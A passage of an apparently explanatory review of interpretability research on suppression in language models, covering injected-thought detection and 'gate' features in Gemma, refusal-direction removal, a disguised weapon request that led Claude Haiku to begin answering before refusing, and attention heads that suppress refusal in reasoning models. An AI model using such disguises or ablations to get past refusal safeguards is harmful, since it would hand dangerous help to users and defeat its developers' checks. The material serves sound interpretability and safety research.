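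Detection means the model reports an injected thought when there is one, and a false positive is the same report when there is none. Identification means naming the right concept. To measure identification separately, the researchers began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish the sentence, which they call forced identification. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the replies and counted incoherent ones as failures.

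Detection is harder to explain than identification. Adding a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in any reply, but the vector has no obvious connection to the idea of an injected thought.

Across 500 concepts, with 100 trials each, the average detection rate was 38.2%. Gemma detected 55 of the concepts in at least 90% of trials (garlic in all of them) and never detected 63 others, such as silk. When the concept was irony, Gemma replied that it noticed nothing but compared itself to a character in "a philosophical joke", so an injected vector can influence a reply without being detected.

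The model gave no false positives in the standard trials, which the researchers numbered from 1 to 10. This result is somewhat fragile, because calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably made the model report an injected thought about apples.

### Features that hold the reply at "No"

To find which parts of the network were responsible for detection, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each attention layer and MLP after the injection with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when the researchers copied it from an injected run into an ordinary one. Replacing whole attention layers had little effect.

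The researchers then used transcoders that Google had released for the model. For each feature, they calculated how strongly it pushed the first word of the reply towards "Yes" or "No", using the same kind of measure that Nguyen and colleagues apply to whole heads and MLPs. They selected the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "No" and called them gates. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". In the experiment, it is most active when nothing is injected, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger.

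Macar and colleagues "ablate" a feature by setting it to the value it has without an injection, not to zero. A gate is more active without an injection, so ablating it strengthens the "No" again. In the opposite intervention, patching, they give a feature in an ordinary run the value it had in an injected run, which weakens the "No" when the feature is a gate.

Ablating fewer than 200 gates lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Patching them into runs without an injection made the model report an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Both effects went in the expected direction, because the researchers had chosen features that push towards "No". The size of the effects is more informative, because they used only values that the features reach in the experiment's own runs.

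The model could still often name the concept after the gates returned to their normal values. Forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the gates affect whether the model reports an injection more than they affect whether information about the concept reaches the output.

The researchers repeated both interventions on the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes". Ablating these features barely changed detection, and patching them produced almost no reports. The model's "Yes" therefore depended much more on the weakening of features that promote "No" than on the features that most directly promote "Yes".

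The gates do not have to switch off completely for the model to detect a concept. For six example concepts injected at a strength of 4, the top gate still had an activation of about 1,700 to 2,300, even for trees, which the model detected 97% of the time.

### How different concepts weaken the same gates

The top gate becomes less active whether the researchers add a concept's vector or subtract it. A single feature responding directly to the injected vector can't do this, because its pre-activation would change linearly with injection strength. If adding the vector lowered it, subtracting the vector would raise it. Macar and colleagues therefore looked for an intermediate stage.

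They call the features in this stage evidence carriers. A simplified version with two carriers shows how the arrangement can work. Let $s$ be the strength of the injection, which is negative when the researchers subtract the vector. One carrier responds to positive values and the other to negative ones:

$$c_+ = \max(0, s), \qquad c_- = \max(0, -s).$$

If both suppress a gate with a connection of strength $\beta$, and the prompt gives the gate a positive input $b$, then

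$$g = \max(0,\; b - \beta c_+ - \beta c_-) = \max(0,\; b - \beta |s|).$$

The gate is highest when $s$ is zero and falls as $s$ moves in either direction, although each carrier responds to only one direction. With enough carriers, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, many unrelated concepts could weaken the same gate.

To find real carriers, the researchers looked for features that became more active as the injection grew stronger, whose activity correlated with detection and forced identification, and whose output pointed against the input of the top gates. Hundreds of thousands of features met these conditions. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to granite. Others respond to interjections or informal changes of subject. The carriers are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, while the gates are in layers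 45 to 61.

Ablating all the carriers for the top gate roughly doubled its activation for the six example concepts, to between 3,800 and 5,950. The researchers had chosen these carriers for their effect on the gate, so an increase was likely. But ablating features with only a weak connection to the gate left its activation almost unchanged, and two other gates showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the carriers suppress the gates.

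Their effect on the reply is much more diffuse.

| Features | Number changed | Detection after ablation | Reports after patching, with no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Under 200 | 39.5% → 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
| Evidence carriers | About 441,000 | 38.6% → 13.8% | About 10.5% |

The 441,000 carriers make up about 7% of the transcoder features in the layers after the injection. Resetting that many features comes close to removing the injection, so the fall in detection is weaker evidence for a specific mechanism than the result for the gates is.

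### How much the circuit leaves out

With the gates returned to their normal values, the model still detected about a quarter as many injections as before. If the gates fully explained detection, it would have detected almost none. Patching the gates reproduced less than two-thirds of the usual detection rate.

The carriers leave more unexplained. Patching all of them produced less than half as many reports as patching the gates directly, but it should work at least as well if the carriers alone weakened the gates. Something else may also weaken the gates, or the transcoders may capture the carriers' effects poorly. The interventions also act only at the last token of the prompt, so they may miss information that reaches the reply from earlier tokens.

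The circuit also explains how a "Yes" becomes possible better than it explains why the model detects some concepts, such as garlic, but not others, such as silk. The top gate was less suppressed for concepts that the model rarely detected, but the correlation between its activity and detection was only −0.228, or about 5% of the variation. A statistical model that used 4,500 features from the later layers predicted 62% of the variation between concepts, so no single gate contains much of the relevant information.

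Macar and colleagues say the role of attention remains unclear. They found no individual head that mattered much, but the attention layers together help carry the injection's effect to later parts of the network.

### Where the default comes from

The researchers tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B and found that the default "No" was absent before the model was trained as an assistant. The base model reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one. The chat model detects a similar share of injections at a strength of 4, but has almost no false positives. Later training therefore seems to have taught the model to say "No" by default, an answer that an injection can override.

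To find the stage responsible, Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, OLMo still had many false positives. They fell to about zero only after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. If $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one, DPO minimises

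$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of a reply under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probability under a frozen copy, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

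The researchers then ran their own training on the fine-tuned copy of OLMo, using 5,000 pairs and changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which is zero for a model that can't tell the two kinds of trial apart.

| Further training of the fine-tuned OLMo model | Detection minus false positives (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
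| Imitating the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The benefit seems to come from the contrast between a better and a worse reply, because imitating the better replies alone did not help. The subject of the pairs matters less. Training only on code gave +8.3 points and training only on multilingual examples gave +14.9, although neither has an obvious connection to injected thoughts. The researchers did not find out how such general training produces the default "No".

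DPO may also be only part of the explanation in Gemma. When the researchers applied it to the Gemma base model, the best result was +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat model.

There is some evidence that training created the gates too, since the top gate responds much less to injections in the base model. However, the researchers examined the base model with transcoders trained on the chat model, which may fit the base model less well. Replacing the outputs of whole MLPs avoids this problem, and when the researchers did this in the base model, no layer stood out. But the base model hardly distinguished the two kinds of trial, so there was little difference to trace to any layer.

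### Removing the refusal direction

Chat models also learn to deny having thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this kept the model from reporting some of the concepts it detected. They calculated a refusal direction from the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless instructions, then removed it from the model. They used a strength of 2 for this test because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths.

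Removing the direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections that the model both detected and correctly identified rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives account for only a small part of the increase in detection, so the original model failed to report many injections that could have affected its answer.

The gates are not just refusal features, because the top gate responded to injections in much the same way after the researchers removed the refusal direction, and layer 45 remained the most important MLP. The chat model therefore seems to have at least two tendencies that favour "No", and injecting a concept weakens the gates without necessarily overcoming the other tendency.

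The researchers removed refusal directions from four other models. At the most favourable settings, this widened the gap between detection and false positives by 14.6 points in OLMo and 58.2 in Gemma, with the other models in between. At a strength of 2, the average gain in OLMo was negligible. Removing a random direction of matching size generally did not help.

### Whether an injection merely pushes towards "Yes"

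A simpler explanation is that some concept vectors make the model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. The model would then seem to detect those concepts even though it had detected nothing unusual.

Macar and colleagues tested a version of this explanation in which detection depends on a single direction alone. They divided the concepts into those the model detected at least 32% of the time and those it detected less often, and took the direction between the two groups' average vectors. They then split each concept's vector into its part along this direction and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time with the matching part of a concept from the other group. Both parts affected detection. For the concepts detected more often, swapping the part along the direction lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping the remainder lowered it to 44.4%. For the other concepts, the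 same swaps raised detection from 8.8% to 34.2% and 32.8%, respectively.

They also injected the difference between two concepts' vectors in both directions, such as garlic minus trees and trees minus garlic. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs of readily detected concepts and 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones, although reversing a vector that pushes the model towards "Yes" would be expected to push it towards "No".

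These tests are good evidence against a single "Yes" direction, but they don't rule out that any large disturbance lowers the model's confidence in its answer. A confident "No" would then move towards "Yes" whichever direction the researchers injected.

Sridharan argues for this explanation in the 2026 forum post *Introspection or entropy?*, based on tests of 14 open models, including the 27B version of Gemma. Injections also raised the logit for "Yes" relative to "No" on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" On average, the shift was no larger for the question about injected thoughts than for the factual questions, although individual models differed greatly in both directions. When the right answer was "Yes", as in "Is the Earth round?", injections pushed several models towards "No". The model's confidence before the injection was the best predictor of the shift.

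Other researchers have found much less effect on factual questions. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues report that injection raised the probability of "Yes" by up to 39.1 percentage points on questions about injection, but by less than 0.2 points on questions whose answer is always "No". Sridharan objects that probabilities can hide a bias towards "Yes". Suppose an injection raises the logit for "Yes" by 4 relative to "No". If "Yes" starts 10 below "No", its probability rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, which looks like no change. If it starts only 1 below, the same shift raises its probability from 27% to 95%. Consistent with this, *Latent Introspection* reports shifts of up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong. Under some conditions, these shifts were larger than those on questions about injection.

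Differences in how researchers apply the vector may explain some of the disagreement. *Latent Introspection* switches the vector off before the model starts to answer. One of its researchers replied to Sridharan that leaving the vector on during the answer adds noise.

Model size may also matter. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a general bias towards "Yes" in small open models, but says larger ones may not have it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found little general bias in two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, but did find a bias specific to prompts about strange experiences. At one setting, injections made Qwen report feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and report that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. The rate was higher there for the real question, whether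 Qwen itself had received an injection, but at many other layers the model was just as likely to say that a different model had received one as to say that it had.

Lederman and Mahowald also examined trials in which the models denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. On factual questions, injections lowered the ratio. The fall in the late layers looks like the effect of a default "No", although they did not search for gate features.

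The best evidence that injection does more than push a model towards "Yes" comes from a test that doesn't ask a yes-or-no question. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten token positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates are optimistic because the researchers had selected concepts that worked well. But neither a bias towards "Yes" nor a general loss of confidence would help a model choose the right position, and injecting random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance.

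Zou and colleagues criticise the earlier study for relying on transcoders, which only approximate the model, and on a language model as judge. They found groups of 32 attention heads that influence whether a model reports a position at all. Restoring the heads' normal outputs during an injection made the answer "none" more common. This supports the idea that separate components control whether a model reports a disturbance. It does not confirm the circuit in Gemma 3 27B, because the heads are in other models, and the experiment does not show that an injection suppresses a default.

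The gate circuit and the loss of confidence may be the same mechanism. The top gates are active before "no" in many kinds of text, so weakening them could make the model less likely to answer "No" to any question. Macar and colleagues do not report what the gates do when a model receives an injection and a question about the shape of the Earth. If the gates weakened just as much then, the circuit would still be real, but it would explain the bias rather than be evidence against it.

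### The circuit and the claim of introspection

Macar and colleagues describe detection as a form of "introspective awareness", but the evidence for suppressed gates doesn't depend on that description. Patching the gates made the model report injected thoughts when there were none, so the gates help control what the model reports, whether or not the report is true.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its states as its own, not merely react when they are unusual. They compared injecting a concept with prompting a model towards it through text alone. Four open models often mistook the prompts for injections, even when instructions explained the difference. A circuit that weakens "No" whenever activity is unusual could produce this mistake. Singh and colleagues still cite the work on gates and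 carriers as a first step towards the kind of internal evidence needed to tell whether models introspect.

The models' wrong guesses also suggest that detection carries little information about which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

Better detection also doesn't imply better self-knowledge in general. Macar and colleagues found that adding a single trained vector to Gemma's activity raised its detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without adding false positives. But with the same vector, Gemma recognised 16.1% of the replies that someone else had written for it, down from 36.3%.

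## A refusal that did not start, with no suppressor found

When Haiku invented a citation for Andrej Karpathy, features for a familiar name had helped to suppress the default that would have stopped it. A refusal can also fail to start because nothing triggers it. Lindsey and colleagues describe a likely example. They asked Haiku for instructions for making a weapon, but disguised the weapon's name so that the model had to work it out. Haiku wrote the name, began to answer, and refused only after it had given some information. When they made the same request without the disguise, it refused at once.

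The researchers did not find anything that suppressed the refusal. Their explanation is a case of missing excitation, in which a component stays inactive or only weakly active because it receives too little excitatory input, not because something else suppresses it.

### How a refusal normally starts

In the attribution graph for the plain request, the weapon's name excites features for weapons. Together with the word "make", these excite features for making that weapon, which excite features for dangerous requests. Those features, with some input from the dialogue format, excite features for harmful requests and refusals, which promote the opening "I".

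This case differs from the default in the Batkin and Jordan prompts. The "can't answer" features receive input in any dialogue, so when they are inactive, something has probably suppressed them. The refusal of a harmful request has to be built up from evidence of harm, so if one step is missing, the refusal features can stay inactive without any suppressor.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training produced this arrangement. The model first learns about many separate kinds of harm from ordinary text, and finetuning then connects them to general features for harmful requests. In support of this, they found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on ordinary text.

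### Three chances to refuse

Haiku could have refused before it wrote the weapon's name, but the graph suggested that it wrote the name without first working out what the request was about. Several groups of features each promoted a part of the word, and their effects combined only in the output probabilities. The model even had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong. At this stage, it had no representation of the weapon that could lead to a refusal.

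That explanation no longer works once the name is part of the reply. Lindsey and colleagues asked why the model didn't refuse as soon as it had written the word. They made graphs for the next few words and found mostly copying and grammar, with no strong pathway towards refusing. The graphs could explain the words Haiku produced, but the researchers acknowledge that the graphs could not explain why a refusal circuit had failed to activate.

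A few words later, Haiku had restated the request in its own reply, and two features for making the weapon were active at about 80% of their level on the plain request. The probability of an immediate refusal was still only about 5%, because the model was more likely to finish the explanation it had begun. However, changing one word of the disguise made a refusal likely at the same place.

The component's inactivity is therefore puzzling only at the second point, when the weapon's name was visible but the refusal features had barely responded.

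### A subject not joined to the request

Since the researchers could not answer their question from the graph, they compared the disguised request with the plain one. They looked for features related to harm or refusal that were active on the weapon's name, and found two plausible candidates. One was active at about 30% of its highest level on the plain request and the other at about 10%. A few more were active earlier in the prompt, but were much weaker or less specific to refusals.

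Two features may be a small part of the mechanism. In a separate analysis of 200 harmful prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals.

In the disguised version, features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were active, but features for making the weapon were not yet active on its name. The researchers hypothesise that Haiku had represented the subject and the request but had not joined the two. The plain version has both in the same short question, whereas in the disguised version the request was in the user's message and the weapon's name was in the model's reply, so attention had to connect them.

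To test this, the researchers took one of the features for making the weapon and activated it on the weapon's name, at ten times the level it reached later in the reply. Features for harmful requests became active, and the model could now refuse immediately. The researchers also steered with features that respond to the name in more general contexts. Across a range of strengths, this raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to 6% at most.

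The second result makes the first more convincing because it shows that strongly activating a related feature isn't enough. The model already represented the weapon, so strengthening that representation should do little if the model had failed to connect the weapon to the request.

The added feature produced a refusal only when the researchers let attention patterns change. Some of its effect must therefore depend on changes in these patterns, which the original graphs treat as fixed. Attention also affected when the model eventually refused. When the researchers set another group of features to zero, the model mostly refused more directly if they held attention fixed, but continued to comply if they let it change.

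The test used a high steering strength, so it shows that the combined idea can trigger a refusal, but an ordinary amount of it might not have been enough. A few words later, the idea was present at close to its normal level and immediate refusal was still improbable, although by then the model was in the middle of a sentence.

### Why the test does not rule out suppression

In this invented example, a refusal feature reaches 30% of its normal activity on a disguised request. Its activity is its positive input minus its negative input.

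| Case | Positive input | Negative input | Activity | Activity after steering adds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| Disguised request, excitation missing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Disguised request, feature suppressed | 10 | 7 | 3 | 13 |

The two disguised cases look the same before steering and respond to it in the same way. Both explanations therefore fit a weakly active refusal feature, and both fit a refusal that appears when researchers add excitation.

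Researchers could test whether Haiku's refusal features were suppressed or lacked excitation by breaking down each feature's positive and negative input in an attribution graph, as they did for the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt. If the features were suppressed, their positive input should be near its level on the plain request, with large negative edges cancelling it. Removing the source of those edges should then make the model refuse earlier. If the features lacked excitation, their positive input should be low, and there should be little negative input to remove.

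Lindsey and colleagues report no such breakdown for the delayed refusal. Missing excitation is still the better-supported explanation, because they identified a particular missing idea and showed that supplying it had the expected effect. But they have not ruled out a suppressor.

The breakdown might also be hard to interpret, because transcoders tend to fit unusual text poorly. Ameisen and colleagues describe a disguised request for malicious software, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised text were uninterpreted error corrections, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. A negative edge from an error correction would show that something had lowered a feature's activity, but not what.

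### A refusal without the combined idea

A later result from the same team complicates the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents its results as preliminary, like those shared at a lab meeting, describes a second prompt that disguises the same weapon. Haiku refused this version immediately. The researchers expected to find features representing the idea of making the weapon, but found none that seemed specific to it. Features for the weapon mostly connected directly to features for harmful requests.

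They then replaced the harmful request with a harmless question about how to detect such a weapon.

| Wording | Asks how to make the weapon | Asks how to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Refuses | Answers |
| First disguise | Begins to answer, refuses later | Answers |
| Second disguise | Refuses | Refuses |

With the second disguise, Haiku refused even the harmless question, and its reply used the word "creating", which wrongly implied that the user wanted to make the weapon. The graph suggests that the word came from the model's representation of the weapon and its tendency to name something it would refuse, not from the question. When the researchers strongly inhibited the refusal features partway through the reply, the model correctly described the topic as detection.

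Anthropic says this appears to contradict the earlier explanation. If Haiku refuses only when it has combined the weapon with a request to make one, it should not have refused here. The steering result still stands, since the combined idea did produce a refusal with the first disguise. But the idea can't be necessary for every refusal, so its absence doesn't fully explain why Haiku began to answer. A full explanation would also have to cover why whatever made Haiku refuse the second disguise didn't make it refuse the first.

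The researchers speculate that the second disguise resembles attacks that Haiku learned to refuse during training. If so, the first disguise would have lacked two sources of excitation, the combined idea and a familiar form of attack. But they found no feature that responded to disguised text in general, and when they traced the harmful-request features back, they mostly reached error corrections. One feature for the weapon excited several harmful-request features, but it was more active on the plain question about detection, which Haiku answered.

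The follow-up also shows how easily one could mislabel the features the hypothesis depends on. In the public set of example texts, one feature seemed specific to making the weapon, but more varied tests showed that it also responded to the weapon's name in usernames and code. The researchers had avoided this mistake by labelling the features with a different set of examples, but a reader with only the public examples could have concluded that the combined idea was present.

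### Suppression through attention

Even if the refusal features lacked excitation, something might have suppressed an earlier step. The hypothesis is that attention failed to bring information about the request to the position of the weapon's name. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, provide a way to investigate such failures. They write the score that determines how strongly a head attends from one position to another as a sum over pairs of features. Leaving out bias and error terms, it is

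$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j,$$

where $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and vector of a feature at the position that is attending, $b_j$ and $u_j$ are the same for the position it may attend to, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head.

Here, the attending position would be the weapon's name, and the other would be the user's request. The score could be low because no pair of features made a large positive contribution, or because some pairs made negative ones. A head could also give the request a reasonable score but little attention, because attention is divided among positions and another one scored higher. In all three cases, the features for making the weapon would receive little input, but only in the first would missing excitation be the whole explanation.

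The method has already helped explain another case that the original graphs could not, in which Haiku gives the opposite of "petit". Kamath and colleagues found that features for "opposite" influenced the relevant attention heads, and that inhibiting these features made the model suggest French synonyms of "small". They did not apply the method to the delayed refusal, and finding important negative contributions still requires manual inspection.

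### Refusals that something does suppress

In some other models, researchers have found components that push against refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would refuse. In several models that often complied with harmful requests, the probe's predicted probability of refusal was high during the reasoning but dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

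To find the cause, they passed the output of each attention head through the probe separately. If $\Delta h$ is what one head adds to the residual stream, its score is

$$s = W^{\top} \Delta h + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant term. A small fraction of heads had a strong negative influence on refusal. Yin and colleagues report that removing just 3% of these heads reduced the share of harmful prompts that succeeded to below 10%.

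This is much closer to the evidence needed to show suppression in Haiku. The signal to refuse was present before it fell, the researchers measured which heads pushed it down, and removing some of those heads restored refusals. But the probe measures activity associated with refusing, not the inputs to a particular refusal feature. The removal tests also used harmful prompts, so they can't distinguish restoring a suppressed refusal from making the models more likely to refuse any request.

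## How suppression escapes common interpretability methods

Yin and colleagues could trace a failed refusal to particular attention heads because the refusal signal was strong before it fell. A component that stays at zero throughout a prompt shows no such drop, and the most common interpretability methods tend to miss it. The reasons differ between methods, and using a second method won't necessarily reveal what the first one missed.

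The earlier invented example makes several of these failures easy to calculate. Its "can't answer" feature has the activation

$$c = \max(0,\; 3 - k),$$

where the 3 comes from the dialogue format and the presence of a name, and $k$ is the strength of recognition. Suppose also that each unit of $c$ adds 1 to the logit for "I", the first word of an apology. On the question about the famous person, $k$ is 5 and $c$ is 0.

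### Attribution graphs leave out silent features

Ameisen and colleagues describe this limitation of their graphs. Their method is practical because researchers can ignore the tens of millions of features that are zero on a given prompt, but this assumes that only active features matter to the reply. They give Haiku's "can't answer" circuit as an example where the assumption fails. To explain why the model hallucinates, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, and the default graph can't show that.

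The omission occurs because each edge in the graph is the activation of its source multiplied by the weight of the connection. In the invented example, the edge from recognition to the "can't answer" feature is 5 × (−1) = −5, but the edge from that feature to the logit for "I" is 0 × 1 = 0. Researchers trace the graph backwards from the output, and to save computation they sometimes start with the features that influence the output most. They would never get to a feature with no influence, so they would not calculate the −5 that explains the reply.

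Lindsey and colleagues worked around this on the Michael Jordan prompt by adding the inactive features by hand. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that this gives up one of the main advantages of the graphs, that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis.

The graphs in two more recent papers also include only features with an activation above zero. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected tokens in a model's written reasoning, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a Gemma 3 model that processes both images and text.

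A partly suppressed feature appears in the graph, but simplifying the graph can hide what weakened it. To rank nodes by their influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues remove the signs of the edges, either by taking absolute values or by setting negative edges to zero. They then scale the edges into each node to sum to 1. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one source and −9 from another, leaving an activation of 1. With absolute values, the sources get 53% and 47% of the credit, as if both had contributed to the feature's activity. If negative edges are set to zero, the first source gets all the credit, and the source that cancelled nine-tenths of the input may disappear from the simplified graph.

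### Small changes have no effect on a silenced unit

Many methods use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when something earlier in the network changes slightly. Removing components one at a time requires a new run of the model for each, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them, which saves a lot of computation when there are millions of features.

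In the invented example, the gradient of the "can't answer" feature with respect to recognition is

$$\frac{dc}{dk} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } k < 3, \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } k > 3. \end{cases}$$

On the question about the famous person, only one of four tests shows that recognition matters.

| Test | Resulting change in the logit for "I" |
|---|---|
| Set the "can't answer" feature to zero | 0 |
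| Lower $k$ from 5 to 4 | 0 |
| Estimate the effect of removing $k$ from the gradient: 0 × (−5) | 0 |
| Remove $k$ | +3 |

The gradient correctly predicts that a small change in recognition will have no effect, but it doesn't predict the effect of a large one. The gradient is zero both for recognition and for a feature with no connection to the "can't answer" feature, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

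The information disappears at the ReLU. The gradient of the pre-activation, $3 - k$, is −1 at every value of $k$, so anyone who already suspected this feature could use it to detect the suppression. However, a gradient that starts at the output has to pass back through the ReLU, which multiplies it by zero. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes freezing the ReLUs in the state they have on the prompt. This makes the effects of features on one another simple to calculate, but it also keeps an inactive feature inactive in the calculation, however its inputs change.

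Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders use JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that stays at zero until the pre-activation passes a threshold and then jumps to a positive value. A feature just below its threshold has a gradient of zero, even though a slight increase in its pre-activation would switch it on.

Gradients work better when suppression is incomplete. If $k$ were 2, the feature's activation would be 1, and the gradient would correctly predict that removing recognition would raise it by 2.

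### Top examples show what excites a unit

Researchers label a "can't answer" feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. Those passages are unlikely to contain the names that switch the feature off.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, raise two objections to studying inhibition in vision models through the images that give a unit its lowest pre-activation. First, the ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so the network makes no use of the difference between a slightly negative value and a very negative one. Second, the images are often hard for people to interpret. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, the most inhibiting images look like the most exciting ones with the colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In later layers, the two sets seem unrelated.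 In the researchers' experiment, participants learned to predict the inhibiting images from the exciting ones in the first layer but not in later layers.

Hamblin and colleagues instead looked for "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. They estimated how much each unit in an earlier layer contributed to the pre-activation $f$, then added up the positive contributions, $E^+$, and the sizes of the negative ones, $E^-$:

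$$f(x) \approx E^+(x) - E^-(x).$$

If both sums are large, the unit would have been active without the inhibition. One unit they examined detects curves with a particular orientation. Plain patches of colour neither excite nor inhibit it, so both sums are close to zero. A tense image might contain one curve that excites the unit and another, elsewhere in the image, that inhibits it. In the invented example, the cake recipe corresponds to the plain patch, and the question about the famous person, with an input of 3 and an inhibition of 5, corresponds to the tense image.

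But tension can also be a side effect of how networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap creates unwanted excitation, which negative weights help cancel. Hamblin and colleagues showed this with small networks that calculate the absolute values of six inputs. In a network with 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output. As the number of units fell, inputs increasingly excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

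In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the images with the largest combined contributions were often the same for many units, which we would expect if much of the inhibition were cancelling this kind of interference. A silent feature with large positive and negative inputs is therefore a good candidate for a suppressed feature, but those inputs may be unrelated to its meaning.

Hamblin and colleagues note that suppression doesn't always require negative weights. For example, the softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one logit lowers the probabilities of the others. A search for large negative weights would miss this kind of suppression.

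### Neurons that respond to something missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study neurons that are active because something is absent. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation:

$$f(\text{input with the concept}) < f(\text{input without it}).$$

A network can build a neuron that fires when a concept is absent by giving it a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, plus some other source of positive input. Haiku's "can't answer" features appear to fit this description, with familiarity as the missing concept and the dialogue format as a source of positive input.

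Two standard methods miss the role of the absent concept. Attribution methods for images highlight the parts of an input that contributed to an output, so they can't highlight something absent from the input. Feature visualisation searches for inputs that maximise a neuron's activation, so it avoids anything that lowers that activation.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated both failures with a tiny network trained to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive connection from red and blue pixels and a negative one from green. The standard methods highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which were equally common in both kinds of image and so gave no information about the answer. To find the missing influence, the researchers examined the same output on images that contained green and looked for the patch that gave it the lowest value. Both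 methods then highlighted the green pixel. They got a similar result with a hand-built motion detector that responds to movement in one direction unless there is also movement in the other.

They then tested for the effect in large image classifiers. For each channel in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, the patches that gave the lowest activation reduced the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches reduced it only to 2.68. In ResNet-50, the average fell from 0.18 to 0.03, compared with 0.16 for random patches. Some fall was likely, since the researchers had chosen patches with low activation. But most of the original image remained to excite the channel, so the size of the fall is good evidence of active suppression. The effect is harder to judge in a third model, ViT-B/16, because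 its average activation was already negative before any patch was added.

The suppressing patches often came from similar classes. For example, patterns from Leonberger dogs suppressed a channel that helps identify Border Collies. This part of the study is qualitative, but it suggests that such suppression helps a classifier rule out close alternatives.

Overlooking how a model uses a feature's absence can also leave an error uncorrected. Hesse and colleagues trained models on pictures of skin lesions in which a colourful patch appeared with every benign lesion and no malignant one. They compared the usual correction, which penalises the model for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, with one that also penalises it for using the patch as evidence against malignancy.

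| Correction during training | Accuracy on images without patches | Accuracy on malignant lesions with patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0% |
| Presence of the patch | 77% | 17% |
| Presence and absence of the patch | 81% | 43% |

With the usual correction, the model still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy, so it usually misdiagnosed malignant lesions when a patch was added. On images without patches, the broader correction matched the 81% average accuracy of a model trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues say the bias was removed, but the 43% accuracy on malignant lesions with patches suggests some of it remained.

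### Filters based on co-occurrence remove suppressors

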